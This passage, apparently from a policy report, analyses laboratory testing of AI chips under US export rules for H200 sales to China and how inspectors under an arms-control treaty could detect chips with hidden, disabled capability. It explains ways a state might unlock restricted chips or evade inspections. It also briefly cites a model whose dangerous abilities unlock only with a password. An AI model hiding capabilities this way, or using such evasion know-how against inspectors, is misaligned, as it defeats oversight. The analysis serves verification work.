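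The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for shipments from other countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. The laboratory tests them there, and the government collects a 25% tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule.

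Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, call the use of outside laboratories relatively novel in US export licensing. These lawyers take it as a sign that BIS was no longer satisfied with self-certification by exporters and manufacturers. A year earlier, BIS had let foundries clear an approved designer's chip based on its data sheet.

### The laboratory's task

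The licence application must state the chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Memory bandwidth covers all memory attached to the chip, inside or outside the package. Interconnect bandwidth is the total transfer rate in both directions over all the chip's other connections, including the one to the host computer but excluding those to other chips in the same package. The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment.

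The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee.

The exporter picks the laboratory and gives BIS its name and address. BIS did not set up an accreditation scheme or publish a list of qualified laboratories with the rule, so an exporter could look for a lenient one. The main safeguard is that BIS can disqualify any laboratory at any time for any reason. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds a replacement.

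The rule requires the laboratory to have the expertise to confirm that four of the five figures, all except peak power, are "at or below" the ones in the application. The laboratory must also certify that the application describes the chip's technical capabilities accurately, which could include power. The exporter must submit the certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the chips leave the country. BIS said in its press announcement that the tests would verify a product's "performance and security", but the rule doesn't list any security features for the laboratory to check.

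The laboratory doesn't have to test every chip. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows a representative sample from each batch, and the laboratory chooses the sample, so that the exporter can't simply hand over suitable chips. BIS did not specify a sample size. If a share p of a large batch differs from the rest, a random sample of n chips contains at least one of them with probability

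1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one chip in a hundred differs from the rest, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the different chips, whether the batch contains 10,000 chips or 100,000. But sampling only helps to find differences between chips, so if the maker has restricted every chip in the same way, testing 300 reveals no more about the restriction than testing one.

The rule does not prescribe a test method either, and neither BIS nor any laboratory appears to have published one. Test conditions affect the result. The Wormhole chip's power limit, for example, cut its speed to about half. Exporters have to name the laboratory only to BIS, and news reports on the H200 exports don't seem to name one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the laboratories look for hidden capability or just run a standard benchmark and compare the result with the data sheet.

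### Why a benchmark can't confirm an upper limit

The laboratory has to confirm that a chip's TPP is "at or below" a declared figure, which requires an upper bound. A benchmark gives only a lower bound, so a slow result doesn't prove that the declaration is right.

Even a chip with no hidden restriction could pass the test while being more powerful than declared, because TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs seldom reach. The H200's TPP corresponds to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the laboratory's program reaches 75% of a chip's peak, an ordinary H200 would score 742 trillion. A chip declared as an H200 but with a peak of 1,300 trillion, 31% higher, would score 975 trillion, which is still below the declared figure. The laboratory could catch this chip by running the same program on an ordinary H200 and comparing the scores, which should match if the sample is an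 H200.

This comparison would fail if firmware slowed the more powerful chip during the test. The laboratory runs the chip with firmware that the exporter supplies, and all four measurements depend on that firmware.

| Declared figure | What a functional test measures | What it could miss | Evidence for an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | The speed of a chosen program | Disabled SMs or slowed tensor cores, as on the H20 | Fuse settings, and circuit designs that show whether anything can override them |
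| Memory bandwidth | How fast the chip reads and writes the memory it can reach | Inactive stacks, or memory running below its normal speed | The number of stacks and their rated speed |
| Interconnect bandwidth | The transfer rate over the active connections | Slowed or disabled links, as on the A800 | The number of links on the die, their full speed and the wiring of the package |
| Packaged memory capacity | How much data software can store and read back | Hidden memory, as on the CMP 170HX mining card | The number of stacks and the capacity of each |

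Memory capacity is the easiest of the four to check physically, using an X-ray of the package and the part numbers of the memory stacks, while TPP has no similarly simple physical check.

### What more the laboratory would need

The laboratory would have to record which firmware and driver it used. It could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and compare the firmware's fingerprint with those of other chips in the shipment. But the buyer might install different firmware after delivery, so the laboratory would also need to know whose signatures the chip accepts and whether the maker has a signed version without the restriction, as Nvidia had for the RTX 3060.

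Fuse settings would show which limits the maker had fixed on the die. If the laboratory could not read them electrically, it could still afford to destroy a small sample. The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* gives a price of around $27,000 per H200. Destroying ten chips would therefore cost about $270,000, or 0.1% of the value of a shipment of 10,000, plus the laboratory work. The earlier results on fuse reading suggest that the greater obstacle would be the lack of a published method for a die this advanced.

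To interpret the fuses, the laboratory would also need the maker's circuit designs and wafer-test records, which the rule does not entitle it to see. But BIS could presumably require such documents for a licence, since it plans to check exporters' certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate".

The laboratory could also raise the chip's power limit, cool it better and see whether it speeds up. The declared peak power is useful too, even though the rule does not list it among the quantities to confirm. If a chip draws far less at full load than an unrestricted chip from the same die, the maker has probably disabled or slowed something, as Nvidia did with the H20. The board's power supply might also limit the performance an unlocked chip could sustain, unless the owner moved the chip to another board.

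With all this evidence, the laboratory could certify that the chip stays below a certain speed with the given fuses and firmware, and say whether exceeding that speed would take a physical attack or only a new file signed by the maker. The current certificate does not have to mention these conditions.

The duty to explain changed specifications would help if a maker sold a slower version of a chip under the same name, since BIS could then ask how the maker had slowed it. It doesn't cover a firmware change that leaves the specifications the same, or an update after export.

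### Why this matters little for the H200

The H200 would stay under the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 even if someone enabled every SM on its die. It has 132 of 144 SMs enabled, and with all 144 running at normal speed its TPP would be about 17,300. The chip would also have to run about 22% faster than normal to reach the limit. Its memory bandwidth would have to rise by 35% to reach the rule's separate bandwidth limit. The H200 therefore qualifies because BIS set high thresholds, and its eligibility doesn't depend on a restriction that someone might remove.

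Nvidia also has little reason to hide any of the H200's speed. It sells the chip openly in the United States, where customers pay for performance and would want any extra speed a firmware update could provide. Customers and independent researchers have used the chip extensively. A laboratory can buy one from a US dealer and compare it with the samples from a shipment.

The limit on volume makes it hard to create a special version for China, because exports of a model are capped at half its US sales, and a model sold only in China would have no US sales. The US government can also punish Nvidia, as a US company, for false statements in a licence application. The volume limit and the threat of punishment provide more assurance about the H200 than a benchmark does.

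The MI325X has much less room under the TPP limit. AMD advertises 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second for it, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and enables 304 of the 320 compute units on its dies. With all 320 working at the same clock speed, the TPP would be about 22,000, which is only 5% higher but over the limit. The state of the disabled units could therefore matter legally for this product.

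The problem would be serious if a chip qualified only because its maker had disabled most of its computing power. A laboratory that tested an H20 under this rule could honestly certify its low TPP, even though the same die might reach nearly seven times that figure with its restrictions lifted. The uncertainty would be even greater for a chip that nobody sold in an unrestricted form, or whose maker was helping the buyer and was beyond the reach of US courts.

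The testing requirement doesn't cover many of the chips for which it would be most useful. It applies when an exporter seeks a licence under the new policy, but makers usually restrict a chip so that it won't need one. The H20 originally needed no licence, and the same may be true of the newer RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of these cards, which it describes as less powerful and export-compliant. If the cards need no licence and Nvidia makes them compliant by disabling parts of a more powerful die, no laboratory has to check how it did so.

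### Licences and shipments in 2026

The Korea Herald reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the time BIS issued the rule, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated that the rule would allow about two million such chips into China, with as much computing power as a typical leading US AI company then owned.

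In February a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told Congress that as far as he knew Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese customers, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* described reports that Beijing had agreed to imports and that Nvidia was restarting production. It added that Washington might limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, including AMD's.

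On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was including Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). On the same day Ferreira (2026) reported in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the approved buyers.

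Republic World, citing Reuters, reports that ten companies have approval. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, summarising a New York Times investigation, refers to dozens, perhaps because the newspaper also counted companies that only handle or resell the chips. One approved company, New Matrix, was registered at a building near Beijing that the newspaper's reporters found empty. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions. A laboratory's certificate does not protect against a buyer like this, because it describes only the chips.

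China was meanwhile deciding on imports one purchase at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have a US licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. CNA, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training AI models, and wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for running the models.

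Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if these chips were exported under licences, laboratories must have certified the shipments first. Nearly all of the chips would have arrived after Kessler's testimony in July, at an average of about 5,000 a day. At that rate, a laboratory would have little choice but to rely on samples.

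The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter ending on 25 October. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sales, some may have arrived by other routes, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

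On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later, the BIS rule that narrowed the use of transistor counts took effect. It also covers the remote use of AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says is meant to stop buyers from getting around export limits by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide a total TPP of more than 12 million, or about 758 H200s at their declared TPP, to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed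 countries. The rule doesn't appear to have changed the laboratory test.

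## A treaty inspection of a chip declared as low-capability

Under US export controls, suspicion falls mostly on the buyer. Nvidia wants to keep exporting, so officials can use its data sheets, test records and signing keys as evidence. Under an international agreement to limit computing power, suspicion could fall on the chipmaker instead. A state might design and make its own chips, sign their firmware and declare them low-capability, and inspectors from a rival state would have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

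No such agreement is in force, but researchers have published detailed proposals for verifying one. They have focused more on checking how known chips are used than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. A registered, unaltered chip with most of its computing power switched off presents a different problem from these three.

### What the proposals say about making chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their measures into 34 categories. Six of the proposals would track chip production, seven would keep a registry of where chips are, and three would send inspectors into the factories. No category deals with a registered chip that has more computing power than its owner declared. The nearest category covers limits on a chip's speed or numerical precision. A treaty that imposed such limits would still need a way to check that nobody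 could remove them.

The two proposals with speed limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. The first, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests monitoring the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. States would also review each other's chip designs and test finished chips for any security mechanisms the treaty requires. Testing for these mechanisms is easier than testing for hidden speed, because the tester only has to confirm that a required feature is present.

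Their account of how to locate chips doesn't mention disabled units, and it uses the definition of an AI chip in US export controls. The H20 is below the performance thresholds in those controls, so a treaty that copied the thresholds could leave H20-class chips out of its registry. A definition based on large HBM capacity and matrix units would include these chips.

The institute's second proposal is a 2025 draft treaty. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would stop production at any factory that inspectors can't track and switch off hardware whose use they can't verify. Switching off a doubtful chip would deal with its hidden capability, but the chip could no longer be used. Koopmanschap and Barten don't list any measure in the draft for rating a die with disabled units.

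In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more pessimistic about examining finished chips. They write that nobody can image all the transistors of an advanced chip without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical. Even a state that tested dozens of chips could not be sure that the others had no hidden circuits. Their section on verifying hardware does not discuss disabled units, and they leave the chip supply chain to other publications. They suggest, as a very hypothetical idea, that rival states could issue licences that set the speed of each other's chips, and adjust that speed during a dispute. This would require the same kind of adjustable restriction that makes the H20 hard to assess.

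Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI models. A state could train a model whose dangerous abilities appear only when someone enters a password, so tests can give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A chip benchmark also gives only a lower bound if the maker can unlock more processors with a signed file.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper's selection of open research problems includes how to check whether a scanned chip layout matches the design files, but has no entry for disabled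 units. Solving the layout problem would not show what the H20 can do, because its layout is the same as the H100's.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a second Oxford paper, argues that no single technique can secure chip production and that the most critical chips should get the strictest checks. For a die sold in several versions, someone would have to decide whether "critical" refers to the chip's declared capability or the capability of the full die. If it refers to the declared capability, an H20 would get lighter checks than an H100.

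### When the maker is under suspicion

Checks on exported chips mostly concern what happens after a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) groups them by whether they verify a chip's location, its user or its use. None of these checks would show a treaty inspector how fast a chip could run. The safeguards that concern the chip itself depend heavily on the maker's honesty, as the table shows.

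| Safeguard | If the buyer is the suspect | If the maker's state is the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Published speed | The maker risks punishment for a false figure | The suspect supplies the figure |
| Signed firmware | The buyer can't sign altered firmware | The suspect can sign it, or order a company to |
| Test records and design files | A cooperative maker can provide them | The suspect could alter them first |
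| Fuse values read through a test port | Useful, since the buyer did not design the port | The suspect designed the circuit that reports the values |
| Comparison with an unrestricted chip | A laboratory can often buy one | The suspect may never have sold one |
| Die area, number of dies and die photographs | Reliable | Still reliable if inspectors choose the samples and count all the production |

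Legal penalties also lose much of their force, because a state that breaks a treaty won't prosecute its own chip company for helping.

Inspectors could compare records from different companies, since one company usually designs a chip, another makes it and a third may test it. If only one of them lied, its records would conflict with the others'. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) considers adversaries who work together at different stages of production. A state that controlled every stage could make all the records agree, but no state has that control over the GH100, which an American company designs and a Taiwanese one makes. To falsify all the records consistently, a state would need a complete chip industry of its own or partners willing to help it cheat.

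### 100,000 declared chips

Suppose that a state declares 100,000 chips with the H20's specifications, and inspectors find that the die inside is equivalent to the H100's. With the H20's TPP of 2,368 per chip, the declared total is

100,000 × 2,368 = 237 million.

With every chip at the H100's TPP of 15,830, the total is

100,000 × 15,830 = 1.58 billion,

or 6.7 times as much. This assumes that 132 SMs work on each die, as on an H100 server module. If all 144 worked, the total would be about 1.73 billion.

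The difference between 1.58 billion and 237 million equals the computing power of about 85,000 H100s. A state would find it hard to hide that many in a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. But if the extra capability is inside chips the state has already declared, there is no secret building to find, and the treaty's registry of chips and locations is complete and correct.

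An error this large could also undermine other parts of a treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make violations much harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. If negotiators aimed for a factor of 100 but calculated it from the declared speed, and the chips were 6.7 times as fast as declared, the run would take only about 15 times as long.

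### Unlocking later, or leaving some lots unrestricted

The state could gain this hidden capability either by restricting all 100,000 chips as declared and unlocking them later, or by leaving the restriction off some production lots and declaring those chips as H20-class anyway.

If the state plans to unlock the chips later, factory tests can't reveal a violation, because every chip is restricted when it leaves the factory. The inspector can find only signs that unlocking is possible, such as working processors behind the fuses, a register that can override them, or a signing key that the chip accepts. Once unlocked, the chips would run faster and probably use more power, and their memory might contain a new licence or changed firmware. If the unlocking was done in software, the operator could reverse it and remove most of these signs.

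Random sampling works well for finding unrestricted lots because their chips are different from the start. Any chip from such a lot would fail a proper speed test, and a laboratory might find that its fuses differ from those of the other chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking one in every 1,000 finished devices for thorough testing, including detailed imaging of at least some of them. Their proposal is for devices that combine an AI chip with a security processor, but inspectors could sample H20-class chips at the same rate, which would give 100 samples from the 100,000 chips. The table shows how likely these samples would be to include an unrestricted chip.

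| Unrestricted chips | Added to the declared total TPP | Chance of detection with 100 random tests | With 300 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 63% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |

A state could therefore hide a few unrestricted chips, but not enough to matter much. Harack and colleagues point out that sampling is weak when a single altered chip can do serious damage, for instance by leaking secret data, and stronger when a cheater has to alter many. Adding computing power falls in the second case because it takes many chips.

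These odds apply only if inspectors draw the samples from all the lots. Suppose the chips come in 100 lots of 1,000, and ten of the lots are unrestricted. An inspector who opens five random lots and tests 20 chips from each also tests 100 chips, but has only a 42% chance of opening an unrestricted lot. The chips within a lot are alike, so testing 20 of them reveals little more than testing one.

A whistleblower is also less likely to expose later unlocking than the production of unrestricted lots, because unlocking probably involves fewer people. Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Producing unrestricted lots would probably involve test operators, the people who route the lots, and whoever keeps the records. Later unlocking might involve only a few engineers who know about an override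 and whoever holds the signing key.

### Four possible responses

A treaty could deal with the uncertainty in several ways. The table compares four, none of which fully replaces the others.

| Response | What it proves | Cost to an honest producer | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every die at full-die capability | An upper limit on the counted chips' computing power, at an agreed clock speed | Each H20-class chip uses up 6.7 times as much of the state's allowance | Die size, rough layout and production volume |
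| Require a smaller die | The missing processors don't exist | A separate design, and fewer uses for imperfect large dies | Die size and rough layout |
| Witness the setting of fuses, then test samples | The chips left the factory restricted | Inspectors on the production line, and some destroyed chips | Test programs, fuse functions and yields |
| Retest chips in use | The tested chips were restricted at the time | Interrupted work and inspectors in data centres | Chip locations, and possibly details of the work |

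### Counting every die at full capability

Inspectors could ignore the restriction, much as US officials do when they count transistors. They would identify the die from a few samples, count how many the state has made, and multiply by an agreed TPP per die. This total would not depend on fuses, firmware or signing keys, so the state could not exceed it by unlocking chips later or by making some lots without the restriction. At about sixty GH100-sized dies per wafer, 100,000 dies require at least 1,700 wafers, which inspectors could count as they leave the factory.

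Agreeing on the TPP is the difficult part if the maker has never sold an unrestricted version. Inspectors could multiply the die's area by the highest performance density anyone has achieved with the same manufacturing process. A better design could exceed this estimate, so the treaty would need a safety margin and a rule about clock speeds.

Counting H20-class chips as H100s could penalize an honest producer. With an allowance of 237 million TPP, a state could own 100,000 of these chips at their declared speed, but only about 15,000 at the H100's speed. Some of the disabled processors are also broken and will never compute. The treaty could give credit for processors that the producer proves are broken, though the earlier yield estimates suggest there are few.

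Negotiators could also raise every state's allowance to make up for the stricter count. This would be fair if all states had the same mix of chips, but a state with mostly restricted chips would still be at a disadvantage. China could reasonably object to counting its H20s as H100s, since they are slow only because of US export rules. China also can't sign firmware for them, because Nvidia holds the keys. A treaty might therefore count a chip at a lower value while a rival controls its keys. But the physical attack on Nvidia's mining card worked without a key, and Harack and colleagues assume that a capable state may be able to defeat any protection on hardware it has unrestricted access to.

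### Requiring a smaller die

A treaty could instead allow a low count only for physically small chips. At the H100's speed per SM, a TPP of 2,368 requires about 20 SMs. If the GH100's 144 SMs fill half of its 814 square millimetres, as in the earlier examples, each occupies about 2.8 square millimetres. A die with 20 SMs and everything else unchanged would measure about 463 square millimetres, and a firmware update could not add the other 124 SMs.

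Measuring a die exposes few secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a precedent in nuclear inspections, where inspectors could sometimes weigh an object and measure its outside dimensions instead of looking at it directly. But size alone can't confirm the declared performance, because at the H100's performance density, a die of 463 square millimetres could have a TPP of about 9,000, nearly four times the declared figure. Inspectors would also have to photograph some of the dies, count the processors, and check that the matrix units in each processor were no larger or faster than declared.

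A separate design is expensive. Over a production run of 100,000 chips, every $100 million in design costs adds $1,000 per chip. The producer would recover some of this through better yields. At the example density of 0.15 defects per square centimetre, about 50% of the smaller dies would be flawless, compared with 30% of GH100 dies, and more of them would fit on each wafer.

The producer would also lose a way to sell large dies with too many faults for the top product. The treaty could still allow these sales but count the chips at full-die capability. The loss might be small, since the earlier calculation suggested that very few GH100 dies are too faulty for an H100 but good enough for an H20.

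Following the treaty could also bring a producer's chip under US export controls. The smaller chip would have a performance density of 2,368 / 463, or 5.1, which is above the limit of 3.2 that the H20 just avoids. That limit guards against combining small chips. A treaty that counted every chip towards a total would not need this guard, but the US government would have to agree to change its rule or make an exception. A new design would also take years and would not affect the restricted chips that already exist.

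### Witnessing the fuses

If the state kept using large dies, inspectors could watch the maker restrict them. Aarne and Petrie propose close oversight of the factories that would make their security processors. Each processor would go to a randomly chosen testing facility run by someone other than its manufacturer, under the eyes of cameras and staff from each group of states. For H20-class chips, the procedure could work as follows:

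1. The maker declares which fuses the product needs, and inspectors record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tester's program.
2. Inspectors watch the tester set the fuses and record each chip's serial number. For 100,000 chips a year, this means about 400 per working day.
3. Inspectors draw random chips from every lot and measure their speed on their own equipment.
4. A laboratory destroys some of these chips to read their fuses, if it has a method that works on such an advanced die.

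This would make it very hard to produce unrestricted lots on the monitored line. It would protect much less against later unlocking, because inspectors might watch the maker blow a fuse without knowing that another circuit can override it.

The treaty could require a physical cut instead of a stored setting. While the surface of the die was still exposed, a laser would cut the power or data lines to each unwanted SM, leaving no bit for firmware to override, and inspectors would photograph the cuts. The designer would have to change the chip so that a laser could reach those lines, but this would probably take much less work than designing a smaller chip. Slowing the tensor cores, which is the H20's larger restriction, would require similar cuts in every SM that stayed on. Repairing the cuts on 100,000 chips would be a huge task.

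Producers would probably resist this response more than the others, because inspectors would learn about their yields and test methods. Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to strongly oppose any verification that could reveal manufacturing secrets. Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral third-party inspectors and sharing data in ways that protect confidential information.

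One such method is a cryptographic commitment, which Harack and colleagues describe for other kinds of data. The maker would give inspectors a short fingerprint of each chip's test record as soon as the test ended, without showing them the record. Inspectors would later choose 100 chips and see only those records, or 0.1% of the total. The maker could not change a record after learning which chips the inspectors had chosen, because the record would no longer match its fingerprint. The maker could still enter false data from the start, so inspectors would also have to test the chosen chips.

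### Retesting chips in use

Factory inspections can't detect whether chips are unlocked afterwards. For that, inspectors would have to visit the data centres, pick chips at random from the registry and measure their speed. Harack and colleagues consider frequent inspections of every chip infeasible, since there are millions, but think random checks would need only a reasonable number of inspectors. They also expect someone walking through a data centre to learn little that is sensitive beyond the building's layout and equipment.

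The main objection is that the operator could restore the restriction before the inspectors arrive. Unannounced visits reduce this risk if they leave the operator no time to do so. If the chips run unlocked on 10% of days, twelve visits a year on random days would have a 72% chance of falling on at least one of those days, and weekly visits a 99.6% chance. Inspectors would also need to control the test, since a restart with the standard driver could hide the unlocking, as on the BC-250.

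Permanent instruments would monitor the chips between visits. At their rated power, 100,000 H20s draw 40 megawatts, while the same number of H100 server modules would draw 70. An unexplained increase towards 70 megawatts would be a strong warning. A steady reading of 40 would be less informative, because an unlocked chip might do more work than declared without using more power. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a draft monitoring system for rival states that operators could add to existing data centres without exposing their private data.

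Inspectors who monitor a chip's work can miss hidden computing if they rely on its declared speed. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which inspectors check that an operator's declared jobs add up to everything its chips could have done. Suppose the operator declares a job that would keep all 100,000 chips busy for 30 days at the H20's speed. If the job's speed depended only on matrix arithmetic, unlocked chips could finish it in about four and a half days. The accounts would still balance, even though the chips were free for other work for more than 25 days.

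Using the H100's speed in the accounts would avoid this error, but an honest operator of H20s would then appear to have left 85% of its computing power unexplained. The operator would have to show that its chips had needed the full 30 days, for example with records from network taps that timed the job as it ran. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the job on a computer that both sides trust, to check that the recorded traffic came from the declared work.
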